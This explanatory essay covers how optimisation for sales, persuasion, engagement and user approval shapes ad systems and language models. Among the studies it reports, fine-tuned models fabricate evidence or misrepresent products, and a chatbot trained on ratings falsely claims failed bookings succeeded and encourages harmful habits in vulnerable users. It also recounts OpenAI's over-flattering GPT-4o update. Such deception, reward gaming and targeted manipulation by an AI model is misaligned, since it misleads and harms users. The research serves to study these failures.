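| Model | Training | Win rate against untrained version | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.52% | 1.27% |
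| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.93% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's abstract pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the study involved no actual purchases. The 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after rejection fine-tuning, which came with a 5.7% relative increase in flagged pitches. The 14.0% is Llama's relative increase in flagged pitches after text feedback, which came with a win-rate gain of 5.9 points. El and Zou kept the same headline figures when they presented the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

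### What a few flagged pitches can show

The number of flagged pitches out of 1,024 rose from about 9 to 15 or 13 for Qwen, and from about 23 to 25 or 27 for Llama. If the samples were independent, chance alone would often produce gaps of five for Qwen and seven for Llama. El and Zou ran the checker three times and averaged the results, which reduces inconsistency in the checker but doesn't show how the results would vary with other products or a second training run.

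El and Zou repeated the experiment with basic facts such as age, education and income in place of the biographies, which gives an idea of the noise. An untrained model's pitches don't depend on the audience, yet the baseline misrepresentation rate was 1.17% instead of 0.91% for Qwen and 2.44% instead of 2.28% for Llama. These differences are about as large as some of the rises that El and Zou attribute to training. Still, misrepresentation rose again in all four comparisons, most clearly for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. Rises in all eight comparisons across both experiments suggest a small but real effect, although the comparisons are not fully independent because they share baselines.

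The checker is another weak point. It agreed with human judgement on 18 of 20 sales pitches, which is reasonable for such a small test. But wrongly flagging 1% of honest pitches would produce about ten flags in 1,024, as many as Qwen's whole baseline. The checker also had to judge borderline cases. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while a trained version's praised its "soft and flexible silicone". The model made up that detail, since the product description didn't mention silicone, but the case may well be silicone.

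Qwen's flagged pitches rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, the largest relative increase in the sales task, but its win rate barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns to win by misrepresenting.

The human test is the study's best evidence about persuasion. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to its win rate with simulated customers. Only 38 people made these comparisons, so the result is less conclusive than 925 independent answers would be. Even so, training on simulated customers seems to have produced pitches that real people liked better. At a flag rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained misrepresentation, so nearly all of the improvement must have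 come from something other than misrepresentation.

Some effects were larger outside sales, but they were less consistent. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts about news articles that contained numbers absent from the article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, too large a change to attribute to chance. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou count any such number as disinformation.

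### Clearer results from persuasion and bargaining

Later experiments trained models in settings where invented facts are easier to count. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror. It had a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it presented was fabricated. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

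The 8-billion-parameter model moved a juror who started at 10% to about 47% on average before training and 96% after it. Its fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. There was less fabrication when the juror started at 50%, which suggests that a sales model could behave worse with customers who are harder to persuade. The increase in fabrication also carried over to a task the models had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house, where the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

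As training went on, the models also became more likely to accept an invented claim as true, even when they were given the evidence. At least some of the false statements therefore came from a model that couldn't tell they were false, which is one way deception can increase without anything resembling intent.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found something similar in bargaining. They trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a buyer or seller, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in AdLlama. The model got better prices and became less honest, with trained sellers' honesty falling by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the average price was higher than the item was worth to the buyer.

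These effects are much larger than those in *Moloch's Bargain*, but they come from simulations. In the Old Bailey experiment, the same language model played the juror and identified the fabrications. Real shoppers can look up a product, return it or complain, and El and Zou acknowledge that the problem might be smaller if people punish invented claims.

### Instructions and penalties

Telling a model to be truthful helps a little at first. When Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of every permitted and forbidden tactic, the smaller model used 6% fewer forbidden tactics and the larger one 14% fewer. The improvement faded once training for persuasion began. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning, then used them in their messages anyway. Training the models on examples of honest persuasion beforehand had a bigger effect, but most of that wore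 off too.

Penalties had a more lasting effect. The team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic in a conversation, so a tactic was worth using only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. This cut forbidden tactics by more than half, but it also limited the improvement in persuasion to about a quarter. Training without penalties had raised persuasion by about 75% for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger one. The best combination started with honest examples from a stronger model and then applied the penalties. For the larger model, this cut forbidden tactics by about 60% and raised persuasion by almost half.

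Coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, fell more than false or distorted claims did. The design of the penalty may partly explain this. It counted the kinds of tactic used, not how often each occurred, so a second invented fact did not increase the penalty. This is a weakness for advertising, where a penalty would mainly need to prevent false claims about the product.

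Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but kept using about as many forbidden tactics as before.

The behaviour rewarded in training seems to matter more than what the model can recognise. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares training models for business results with training them for honesty, in simulated situations such as a customer asking for a refund. One model's deception rate was 21% before training, 23% to 25% after training for business results and 17% to 18% after training for honesty. The researchers call this directional evidence, not a confirmed replication.

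### A sales model with real customers

The results of a large field trial appear more encouraging. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a shopping chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. One stage of training favoured replies followed by progress towards a sale over replies after which the customer stalled or left. Another used 34,000 examples to teach limits, such as not making claims that were absent from the shop's catalogue. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly showed visitors no chatbot, Javo, or a chatbot based on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2. Some sites also had a group that could chat with human staff.

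Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who used a chatbot, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's. Auditors who didn't know which chatbot they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. Returns and complaints were slightly lower than with no chatbot. Tannenbaum also cites an earlier trial on a large retail platform, in which a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% without worsening return rates or ratings.

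Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no public registration or independent statistical review. A filter also checked both chatbots' prices, discounts and policy statements, so the audit doesn't show what either would have written without it. Still, the trial is a counterexample to the idea that training a model to sell must make it less accurate.

Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo without the lessons on limits. It scored 7.13 out of 10 in simulated selling, compared with 7.01 for the full version, a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate test of following a shop's rules while handling customers' requests, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version. The lessons therefore seem to have reduced simulated sales only slightly, if at all, but no real customers used the version without them.

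## How the definition of a result changes what the system does

Ad auctions, A/B tests and language models that write ads all use records of which ads worked. Someone has to decide what counts as a result and which ad gets credit for it. These decisions are part of the objective, because the software optimises for whatever is counted.

Meta's developer reference page *Ad Account Adsets* describes the attribution setting as "used for attributing conversions for optimization", not just for reporting. If an advertiser optimises for purchase value, the software tries to maximise the total value of purchases made within the attribution window, the period after a click or view in which a purchase counts. With a seven-day window, a purchase on the eighth day doesn't count as a success, so it doesn't lead the software to look for similar buyers.

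### How an ad gets credit for a sale

Suppose a woman likes an Instagram ad for running shoes on Monday. On Thursday she searches for the brand on Google, clicks a search ad and buys a pair. Which ad gets the credit depends on the rule:

- Click-through attribution credits an ad that the buyer clicked within a set period before buying, by default seven days on Meta. The search ad would qualify under the same rule, and the Instagram ad would too if a like counts as a click.
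- View-through attribution credits an ad that the buyer saw but didn't click. Meta's default is one day, so Monday's view is too old.
- Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer clicked, which is the search ad.

If a like counts as a click, Meta and Google can each claim the sale of the same pair of shoes. Neither record establishes whether the ads made a difference, since the buyer may have decided to buy the shoes before seeing either ad.

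Long windows give ads credit for purchases that would have happened anyway. A customer who buys coffee every two weeks, regardless of advertising, will always buy within 28 days of seeing an ad. She will buy within seven days half the time, and within one day about 7% of the time. Short windows miss the customer who spends three weeks choosing a mattress but count the one who buys tonight because of a countdown timer. An advertiser who judges ads by next-day purchases may therefore end up favouring ads that pressure people over ads that inform them.

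Last-click attribution favours search ads, because people often search for a product just before buying it. According to a Meta document described in PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact*, such rules credit other channels with 31% of the sales that Meta's ads caused. Meta has an interest in reporting a high figure, but it is plausible that these rules undercount sales from its ads.

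Platforms also can't match every purchase to an ad, for example when an iPhone user refuses tracking. They fill some of the gaps with modelled conversions, which are estimates of the missed purchases based on the ones they could match. The estimates will be wrong if people who refuse tracking buy differently from people who allow it. Meta labels some metrics as estimated and others as in development, and advises caution in using the metrics in development for strategic planning.

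### Meta's changes to windows and clicks

Meta has narrowed its attribution rules several times. In January 2021, as it prepared for Apple's coming limits on iPhone tracking, Meta announced that the default click window in its reporting software would shrink from 28 days to 7 (*Preparing Our Partners API Endpoint Changes*, 2021). Meta's *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates* (Cutlip, 2025) announced that the software would stop returning results for 7-day and 28-day view windows on 12 January 2026. Advertisers can still get results for 1-day view windows and for 1-day, 7-day and 28-day click windows. These changes affected the reports advertisers use to divide their budgets, but did not directly change how Meta delivers ads.

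In March 2026 Meta changed what counts as a click when it credits a sale to an ad. Until then, if someone liked, shared or saved an ad and bought from the advertiser within the attribution window, Meta could count the sale as click-through. PPC Land's *Meta rewrites click attribution rules, finally aligning with Google Analytics* (2026) quotes Meta's announcement that, for website and in-store sales, click-through attribution would "exclusively include link clicks". Facebook had stopped charging advertisers for likes, shares and comments as clicks in 2015 (Fortune, 2015), but for more than ten years afterwards it could still count a like as a click when crediting a sale.

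Likes, shares and saves now belong to a separate category called engage-through attribution, which has a one-day window. Meta therefore no longer counts the woman who liked the shoe ad on Monday and bought on Thursday. Jon Loomer, who teaches people to buy Meta ads, expects most advertisers to see little difference. In *Click-Through Attribution Now Requires a Link Click*, he thinks the change will be most visible in remarketing, which shows ads to people who have already dealt with the seller. These people are especially likely to buy for reasons unrelated to the ad. He also points out that a "link click" still includes tapping to call the seller, send a message or open a form.

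At the same time, Meta loosened its rule for engaged views. A purchase now counts as one if the person watched at least five seconds of a video ad within the previous day, down from ten. Meta argues that people on its apps now act faster after seeing an ad. The new threshold may be more realistic, but it also credits video ads with more sales that they did not cause.

A new definition of a result can change ad delivery even if buyers behave as before. Suppose an advertiser tells Meta to keep the average cost per purchase at $20, and currently gets 50 purchases for $1,000. If the new definition excludes five of those purchases, the recorded cost rises to about $22 each and the software may bid less. Leaf Signal's *What Meta's March 2026 attribution update means for your reporting & performance* warns advertisers with tight bid targets about this.

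### Sales that would have happened anyway

An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. Attribution rules count other conversions too, which gives platforms a reason to show ads to people who were going to buy anyway. Firms want to reach people whom advertising will sway, but they usually reward ad platforms for reaching people with a high overall chance of buying. *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) examines this conflict using a randomised field experiment.

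Maximising recorded conversions and maximising the purchases an ad causes can favour different audiences, as an invented example shows. Of 10,000 regular customers, 5% would buy without an ad and 5.1% with one. Of 10,000 strangers, 0.1% would buy without an ad and 0.6% with one. If every buyer who saw the ad counts as a conversion, showing it to the regulars yields 510 conversions and showing it to the strangers yields 60. But the ad caused only 10 of the regulars' purchases, compared with 50 of the strangers'. A platform that earns more when it records more conversions will choose the regulars. The two aims would not conflict if the people most likely to buy were also the people the ad influenced most.

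The most reliable way to count incremental conversions is an experiment. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, by Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta, describes Meta's version, called a lift test. Meta randomly assigns people to a test group, which can see the ad, or a control group, which can't. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, the software removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad instead. The test compares all purchases in the two groups, whether or not an attribution rule would have credited the ad.

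If a million people who could see the ad make 5,000 purchases and a million in the control group make 4,600, the best estimate is that the ad caused 400 purchases. The 95% confidence interval from chance alone is about 210 to 590. A small advertiser can't run a test that large for every headline.

Meta now offers an alternative that requires no experiment by the advertiser. Since June 2025, advertisers worldwide have been able to choose incremental attribution, which uses models to predict whether an ad caused each conversion (Loomer, 2025). They can "toggle the setting on", according to a Meta statement in Marketing-Interactive's *Meta expands ad control options with AI-powered tools*. The click and view windows then disappear from the settings. AnyTrack's *Meta incremental attribution model* repeats Meta's example of a campaign with 100 recorded conversions, 70 of them incremental according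 to the model. The advertiser sees a result of 70, and the software optimises for more conversions of that kind.

PPC Land reports that advertisers in Meta's tests got 46% more incremental conversions on average than with standard campaigns. That would be a substantial improvement for advertisers. Still, the model only predicts whether an ad caused a conversion, and its errors become part of the new objective. In *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, the agency Seer Interactive compared results from several accounts with Google Analytics and got a lower incremental share, 67%. Google Analytics has its own attribution rules, so the comparison doesn't show which figure was more accurate.

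### When two versions reach different people

A lift test compares an ad with no ad, but advertisers more often want to know which of two ads is better. An ordinary A/B test on a platform may not answer that question. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that the platform randomly decides which version each person is eligible to see, but its delivery software then chooses which eligible people see it. Through this process, called divergent delivery, the two versions can reach different audiences, as the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads did.

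In 2018 Braun and Schwartz helped the City of Detroit test recruitment ads on Facebook and Instagram. The 14 ads, including two unrelated public service announcements, were shown 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for the ads featuring a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of the audience for those featuring a male patrol officer. The difference is modest, but advertisers can see results only by broad traits such as age and gender. The software uses much more detailed data to choose who sees each ad, so correcting the gender balance would not make the audiences comparable.

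Divergent delivery can even reverse the result. In this invented example, one ad for a sleep supplement is clear about the product and the other is vague:

| | Clear ad | Vague ad |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate among people who often click ads | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Click-through rate among everyone else | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| Share of impressions shown to people who often click ads | 20% | 40% |
| Overall click-through rate | 1.1% | 1.5% |

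The clear ad has a 10% higher click rate among both kinds of people, but the vague ad wins the test by more than a third because it reached twice as many frequent clickers. An advertiser might wrongly conclude that vague wording persuades people, and use it in emails and on posters. A language model trained on the result would learn the same mistake.

Even with a control group for each ad, comparing the ads mixes the effect of their wording with the effect of delivery, because the ads reach different audiences. The control groups give a sound estimate only of what each ad did for its own audience.

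Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta from the spring of 2025. They compared the two audiences in each test on 86 characteristics, most of them numbers from the summary of each user that Meta uses to rank ads. The audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of these comparisons, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 lift tests.

Burtch and colleagues defend the design of the A/B tests, arguing that most advertisers want to know how each ad will perform when Meta delivers it normally. This is reasonable for an advertiser who will keep running the ads on Meta. In the example, the vague ad would get more clicks there. But they also accept that such a test can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of delivery, and doesn't show which ad causes more additional sales, because it counts only sales that the attribution rules credit.

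Advertisers can make the audiences more alike by giving both versions of an ad the same goals, budgets, bids and targeting, and by fixing where the ads appear. With the strictest settings, the researchers found no sign of imbalance. Only three of the 181,890 tests met those conditions, though a search over two years found 17 more. Most of advertisers' conclusions about which wording works probably partly reflect who saw the ads.

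### A sale won by deception is incremental

An advertiser that knew exactly which purchases each ad had caused could stop paying for sales that would have happened anyway. But if a misleading ad leads someone to subscribe when she thinks she is buying a single bottle, her subscription would still count as a sale the ad caused.

An advertiser might run two campaigns that cost $1,000 each. An accurate reminder to existing customers gets credit for 100 purchases, of which 70 would have happened anyway. A misleading ad shown to strangers gets credit for 60, of which only three would have happened anyway. The reminder costs less per credited purchase ($10 compared with about $17), but the misleading ad costs less per incremental purchase, meaning one that would not have happened without the ad (about $18 compared with $33). If the advertiser switched from counting credited purchases to counting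 incremental ones, which is the better measure, it would move money to the misleading ad.

An honest ad that introduced strangers to a good product could do just as well as the misleading one. Whether better measurement helps people or harms them depends on what remains in the score once the irrelevant sales are gone. The earlier model divided an ad's response into usefulness, u, and misleading pull, b. Let a third part, a, stand for credited sales that would have happened anyway. It is independent of the other two, follows a normal distribution, and has a standard deviation of 3, while that of u remains 1. Selecting the best of ten ads then gives these average net values to people (u − b), before and after a perfect measure of incrementality removes a from the score:

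| Spread of misleading pull | Credited sales | Incremental sales only |
|---|---|---|
| σb = 2 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| σb = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The irrelevant sales acted as noise, which weakened selection in both cases. Removing them makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse.

Incremental measurement could protect some vulnerable people. Offers produce few incremental bets from a gambler who would bet every evening anyway, so a company that measured well would not spend money sending them to him. But if an offer leads a gambler who has managed to stop to start again, his new bets are incremental, so such a system would target customers like him.

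This argument follows from the definition. Meta's reported gain of 46% doesn't separate satisfied buyers from misled ones, so it can't show how often the argument matters in practice.

### Two ads and their refunds

An obvious improvement is to subtract refunded sales. In this example, the advertiser shows each of two ads 100,000 times. Ad A gets 1,000 clicks and ad B gets 1,300, and 4% of clicks become purchases. Later, 5% of A's buyers and 30% of B's ask for refunds. The last column gives the number of impressions each ad needs for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

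| Average result per 100,000 impressions | Ad A | Ad B | Impressions needed per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,300 | 20,000 |
| Purchases | 40 | 52 | 500,000 |
| Purchases kept | 38 | 36.4 | 23 million |

B gets more clicks and purchases, but A gets more purchases that customers keep. With 100,000 impressions each, though, A would lead on kept purchases in only about 55% of tests and B in about 40%, with the rest tied.

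Cost is a large part of why teams still choose ads by clicks. At $10 per thousand impressions, comparing the two ads reliably would cost about $400 using clicks, $10,000 using purchases and $460,000 using kept purchases. The last figure is far more than the answer is worth to a company deciding between two headlines. A manager who uses clicks may know that they are a poor measure of sales but be unable to afford a better one.

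The refund rates themselves are much easier to tell apart. On average, two of A's 40 buyers want their money back, compared with about 16 of B's 52. A test of this size would detect a difference that large about nine times in ten. (In the earlier example of two sign-up pages, the refund rates were only 2% and 5%, so the company needed hundreds of subscribers.)

The team therefore can't tell which ad will leave it with more sales, but it knows that B disappoints more customers, because B produces nearly eight times as many purchases that people want to undo. Before the cost of handling refunds, the two ads are worth almost the same to the seller, so the seller would lose very little by choosing A.

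### Outcomes that rarely enter the count

Even if the seller knows about the refunds, the platform may not. Google's *About conversion adjustments* explains how advertisers can withdraw a recorded conversion when a customer returns a product or cancels a booking. The advertiser has to keep an identifier for each transaction and send Google the corrections, which also affect automated bidding. For hotel ads, automated bidding ignores corrections that arrive more than seven days after the conversion, although reports accept them for up to 55 days. If a guest cancels in the third week after booking, the bidding software still counts the booking as a success.

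Google lets advertisers adjust conversions they have already uploaded, but Meta and LinkedIn have no equivalent, according to *Adjust already-uploaded conversions (Google only)*, a technical guide from the software company Zernio. Meta's standard list of events that advertisers can optimise for includes purchases, subscriptions, free trial starts and additions to a wish list, but not refunds, complaints or cancellations. Advertisers can define their own event, such as "kept the product for 30 days", but that would fall outside a seven-day window.

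Advertisers can also tell Meta's software to maximise profit margin or a customer's lifetime value, using a field that Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025) dates to May 2025. This could lower the value the software assigns to sales that often end in refunds, but a customer who pays for a year without noticing the charge would still have a high lifetime value.

Five kinds of outcome rarely return to the software that chose the ad:

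- Refunds reach the seller, who may have no way to pass them on or may not bother.
- Complaints often go to a bank, a regulator or a review site, none of which knows which ad the customer saw.
- Cancellations can come months after the attribution window has closed, and a difficult cancellation process delays them further.
- Regret may leave no record at all, especially if people blame themselves for a bad purchase.
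- Harm to third parties falls on people who never saw the ad, such as a gambler's family or an honest competitor who lost the sale.

Nearly everything left out would count against an ad, so the omissions make ads look better than they are. Platforms do collect some negative feedback, for instance when people hide an ad, and can include it in the auction's quality term.

Adding refunds to the objective, so that the software maximises purchases kept, would help. The software could then succeed by finding people who like the product, but it could also succeed by showing ad B to people who rarely ask for their money back.

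## Engagement, feedback loops and advertising in chatbots

An ad-funded platform can show ads only while people are using it, so it has reason to optimise everything around the ads too, including the posts in a feed and the answers from a chatbot. These affect how long people stay and, over months, what they come to want.

### Why extra time is worth money

Suppose someone looks at 200 items a day in a free app, and a quarter of them are ads. At $10 per thousand impressions, the platform earns 50 cents from those 50 ads. If a new way of ranking the feed keeps the person there for 220 items, and ad prices hold, the platform earns 55 cents, or 10% more, without finding new advertisers or improving its ads.

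The extra items also supply data, because models such as Meta's GEM use what people do with ordinary posts to predict how they will respond to ads.

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* says that today's social platforms aim to keep people entertained, to maximise their use of the platform and exposure to ads. That goal is too general to rank posts by, so the software predicts measurable responses, such as likes, replies and viewing time, and ranks posts by those predictions.

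Subscription services also want customers to come back, but they earn nothing extra when a paying customer stays another hour. An ad-funded platform earns something from every extra hour, as long as people don't get so tired of it that they leave for good. Platforms therefore also test their ranking systems for retention, or how many people keep returning. Retention is a better check than minutes viewed, but still a weak one, because people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model keep returning as long as they gain anything at all.

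### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The best evidence on what engagement ranking promotes comes from Twitter (now X). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a plain list of recent tweets. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

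The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, hiding them during collection. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

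The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the plain list, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the plain list about 63% of the time. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side. It made them slightly happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make readers less angry and sad, because they reasoned that a platform testing for retention would want people to leave in a good mood.

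Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. Yet survey participants said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the plain list, and wanted its political tweets less. The idea that the software simply learned what people like does not easily explain this, unless behaviour is a better guide to people's preferences than their survey answers. Some people may enjoy a political fight and be reluctant to admit it in a survey.

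The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. People who choose for themselves may therefore end up with a feed that is calmer but more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so their results can't show what a platform with millions of posts could do.

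In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compare the values expressed in 715 American users' feeds with the values those users hold. They also find a mismatch, which they trace to tensions within engagement.

The Twitter audit excluded ads, so it can't show whether an angrier feed leads to more sales. It also doesn't establish lasting effects on people. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking system on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. Those experiments couldn't capture the slower effect of writers learning what the ranking rewards and producing more of it.

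### How a system can gain by changing people

Over many interactions, a system can raise its score by finding what a person responds to or by changing it. In a hypothetical example, a video app earns 10 cents a day in ads from a man who likes cooking videos. On days when it mixes in videos about getting rich by trading, it earns 9 cents, because he finds them less interesting. But each of those days makes him a little more responsive to ads for trading courses, which adds 0.1 cents to every later day's earnings.

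Cooking earns more in a one-day test. But suppose one version of the software shows the mixture for ten days and then goes back to cooking. It earns 94.5 cents in the first ten days, compared with $1.00 for cooking alone, and 11 cents a day after that. By day 30 it has earned about $3.15, compared with $3.00, so the version that changed him does better in a 30-day test. A longer test captures more refunds and complaints, but it also credits the software for any change in people that makes them more profitable.

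In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this problem in general form. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the population that supplies its data. A system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making people easier to predict, either by shifting their interests or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if a system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns only from immediate clicks doesn't learn how today's recommendation affects next month's clicks.

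In one test, a learner can give up half a point in the current round to make the next round worth a full point more. Giving up the half point is better in the long run, but the researchers set the learner to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should keep the half point. Ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began giving up the half point. This happened because learners that gave it up by chance had higher scores when the copies were made, even though no individual learner was optimising for future rounds.

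A company does something similar if it runs several ranking systems on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the best retention. Even if each system learns only from immediate clicks, this choice can favour a system that changes its users.

The same team simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. Some of this was inevitable because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated readers changed. Still, changing the training method increased the drift even though the objective stayed the same.

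The researchers also tried moving the learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Preventing all change in users' views would be a poor aim, since good arguments also change people's minds.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed does, because it writes every sentence itself and people tell it about their problems. Companies can also train it on what users think of its answers, for instance by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up. This feedback is free, and it tracks satisfaction more closely than viewing time does.

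In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model can learn from training on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

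In one setting, the model had to book something for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for supporting it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

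Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2%. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this even when the backgrounds didn't say that the users were gullible.

A made-up set of approval rates shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of the easily influenced ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are easily influenced, the average approval rates are:

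- 78.8% for giving everyone sound advice
- 11.6% for encouraging everyone
- 80.2% for encouraging only the easily influenced

The highest-scoring policy tells the two groups apart, but a company watching the average would see a gain of only 1.4 points. If it read 50 conversations at random, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved an easily influenced user. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language would not have revealed the problem either, since the trained model scored the same as the original in the experiment where 2% of users were easily influenced.

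Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect.

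The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems there, and they designed the simulated users' ratings. Real users may rarely reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. But the 2% result requires only a small minority to reward bad advice, and it seems plausible that a small minority would reward milder faults such as flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and too ready to endorse users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post that May, it said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the combination of this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off,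 but the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so a wish to sell impressions can't directly explain the episode. It shows that approval ratings and an A/B test can both favour a model that its developer soon judges to be worse. Unlike the experiment, it doesn't show a model singling out vulnerable people.

### What OpenAI promises about ads in ChatGPT

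OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*, and began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States the following month. The ads appear below answers for people on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's central promise is that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels the ads and separates them visually from the reply. In its January principles, it also states that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

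The ads go through an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how it worked as of May 2026. Advertisers could pay per thousand impressions or per click. The software weighted bids by relevance, judged mainly from the conversation, and based the winner's price on the competing bids instead of charging its full bid. If personalisation was on, the choice of ad could also draw on past chats and past responses to ads. The auction therefore creates much the same incentives as Facebook's ad auctions, but the system learns from conversations instead of browsing history.

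In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that people seldom dismissed the ads, and that ads were becoming more relevant as it learned from feedback. These results are encouraging, but people may seldom dismiss the ads because they like them or because they ignore them. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that by 31 August ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

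Keeping ads out of the answers prevents advertisers from buying recommendations in the text, but a conflict remains because longer conversations create more places for ads and more information for choosing them. The statement about time spent addresses this conflict directly. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because a friendly follow-up question might be intended to help the user or to prolong the visit.

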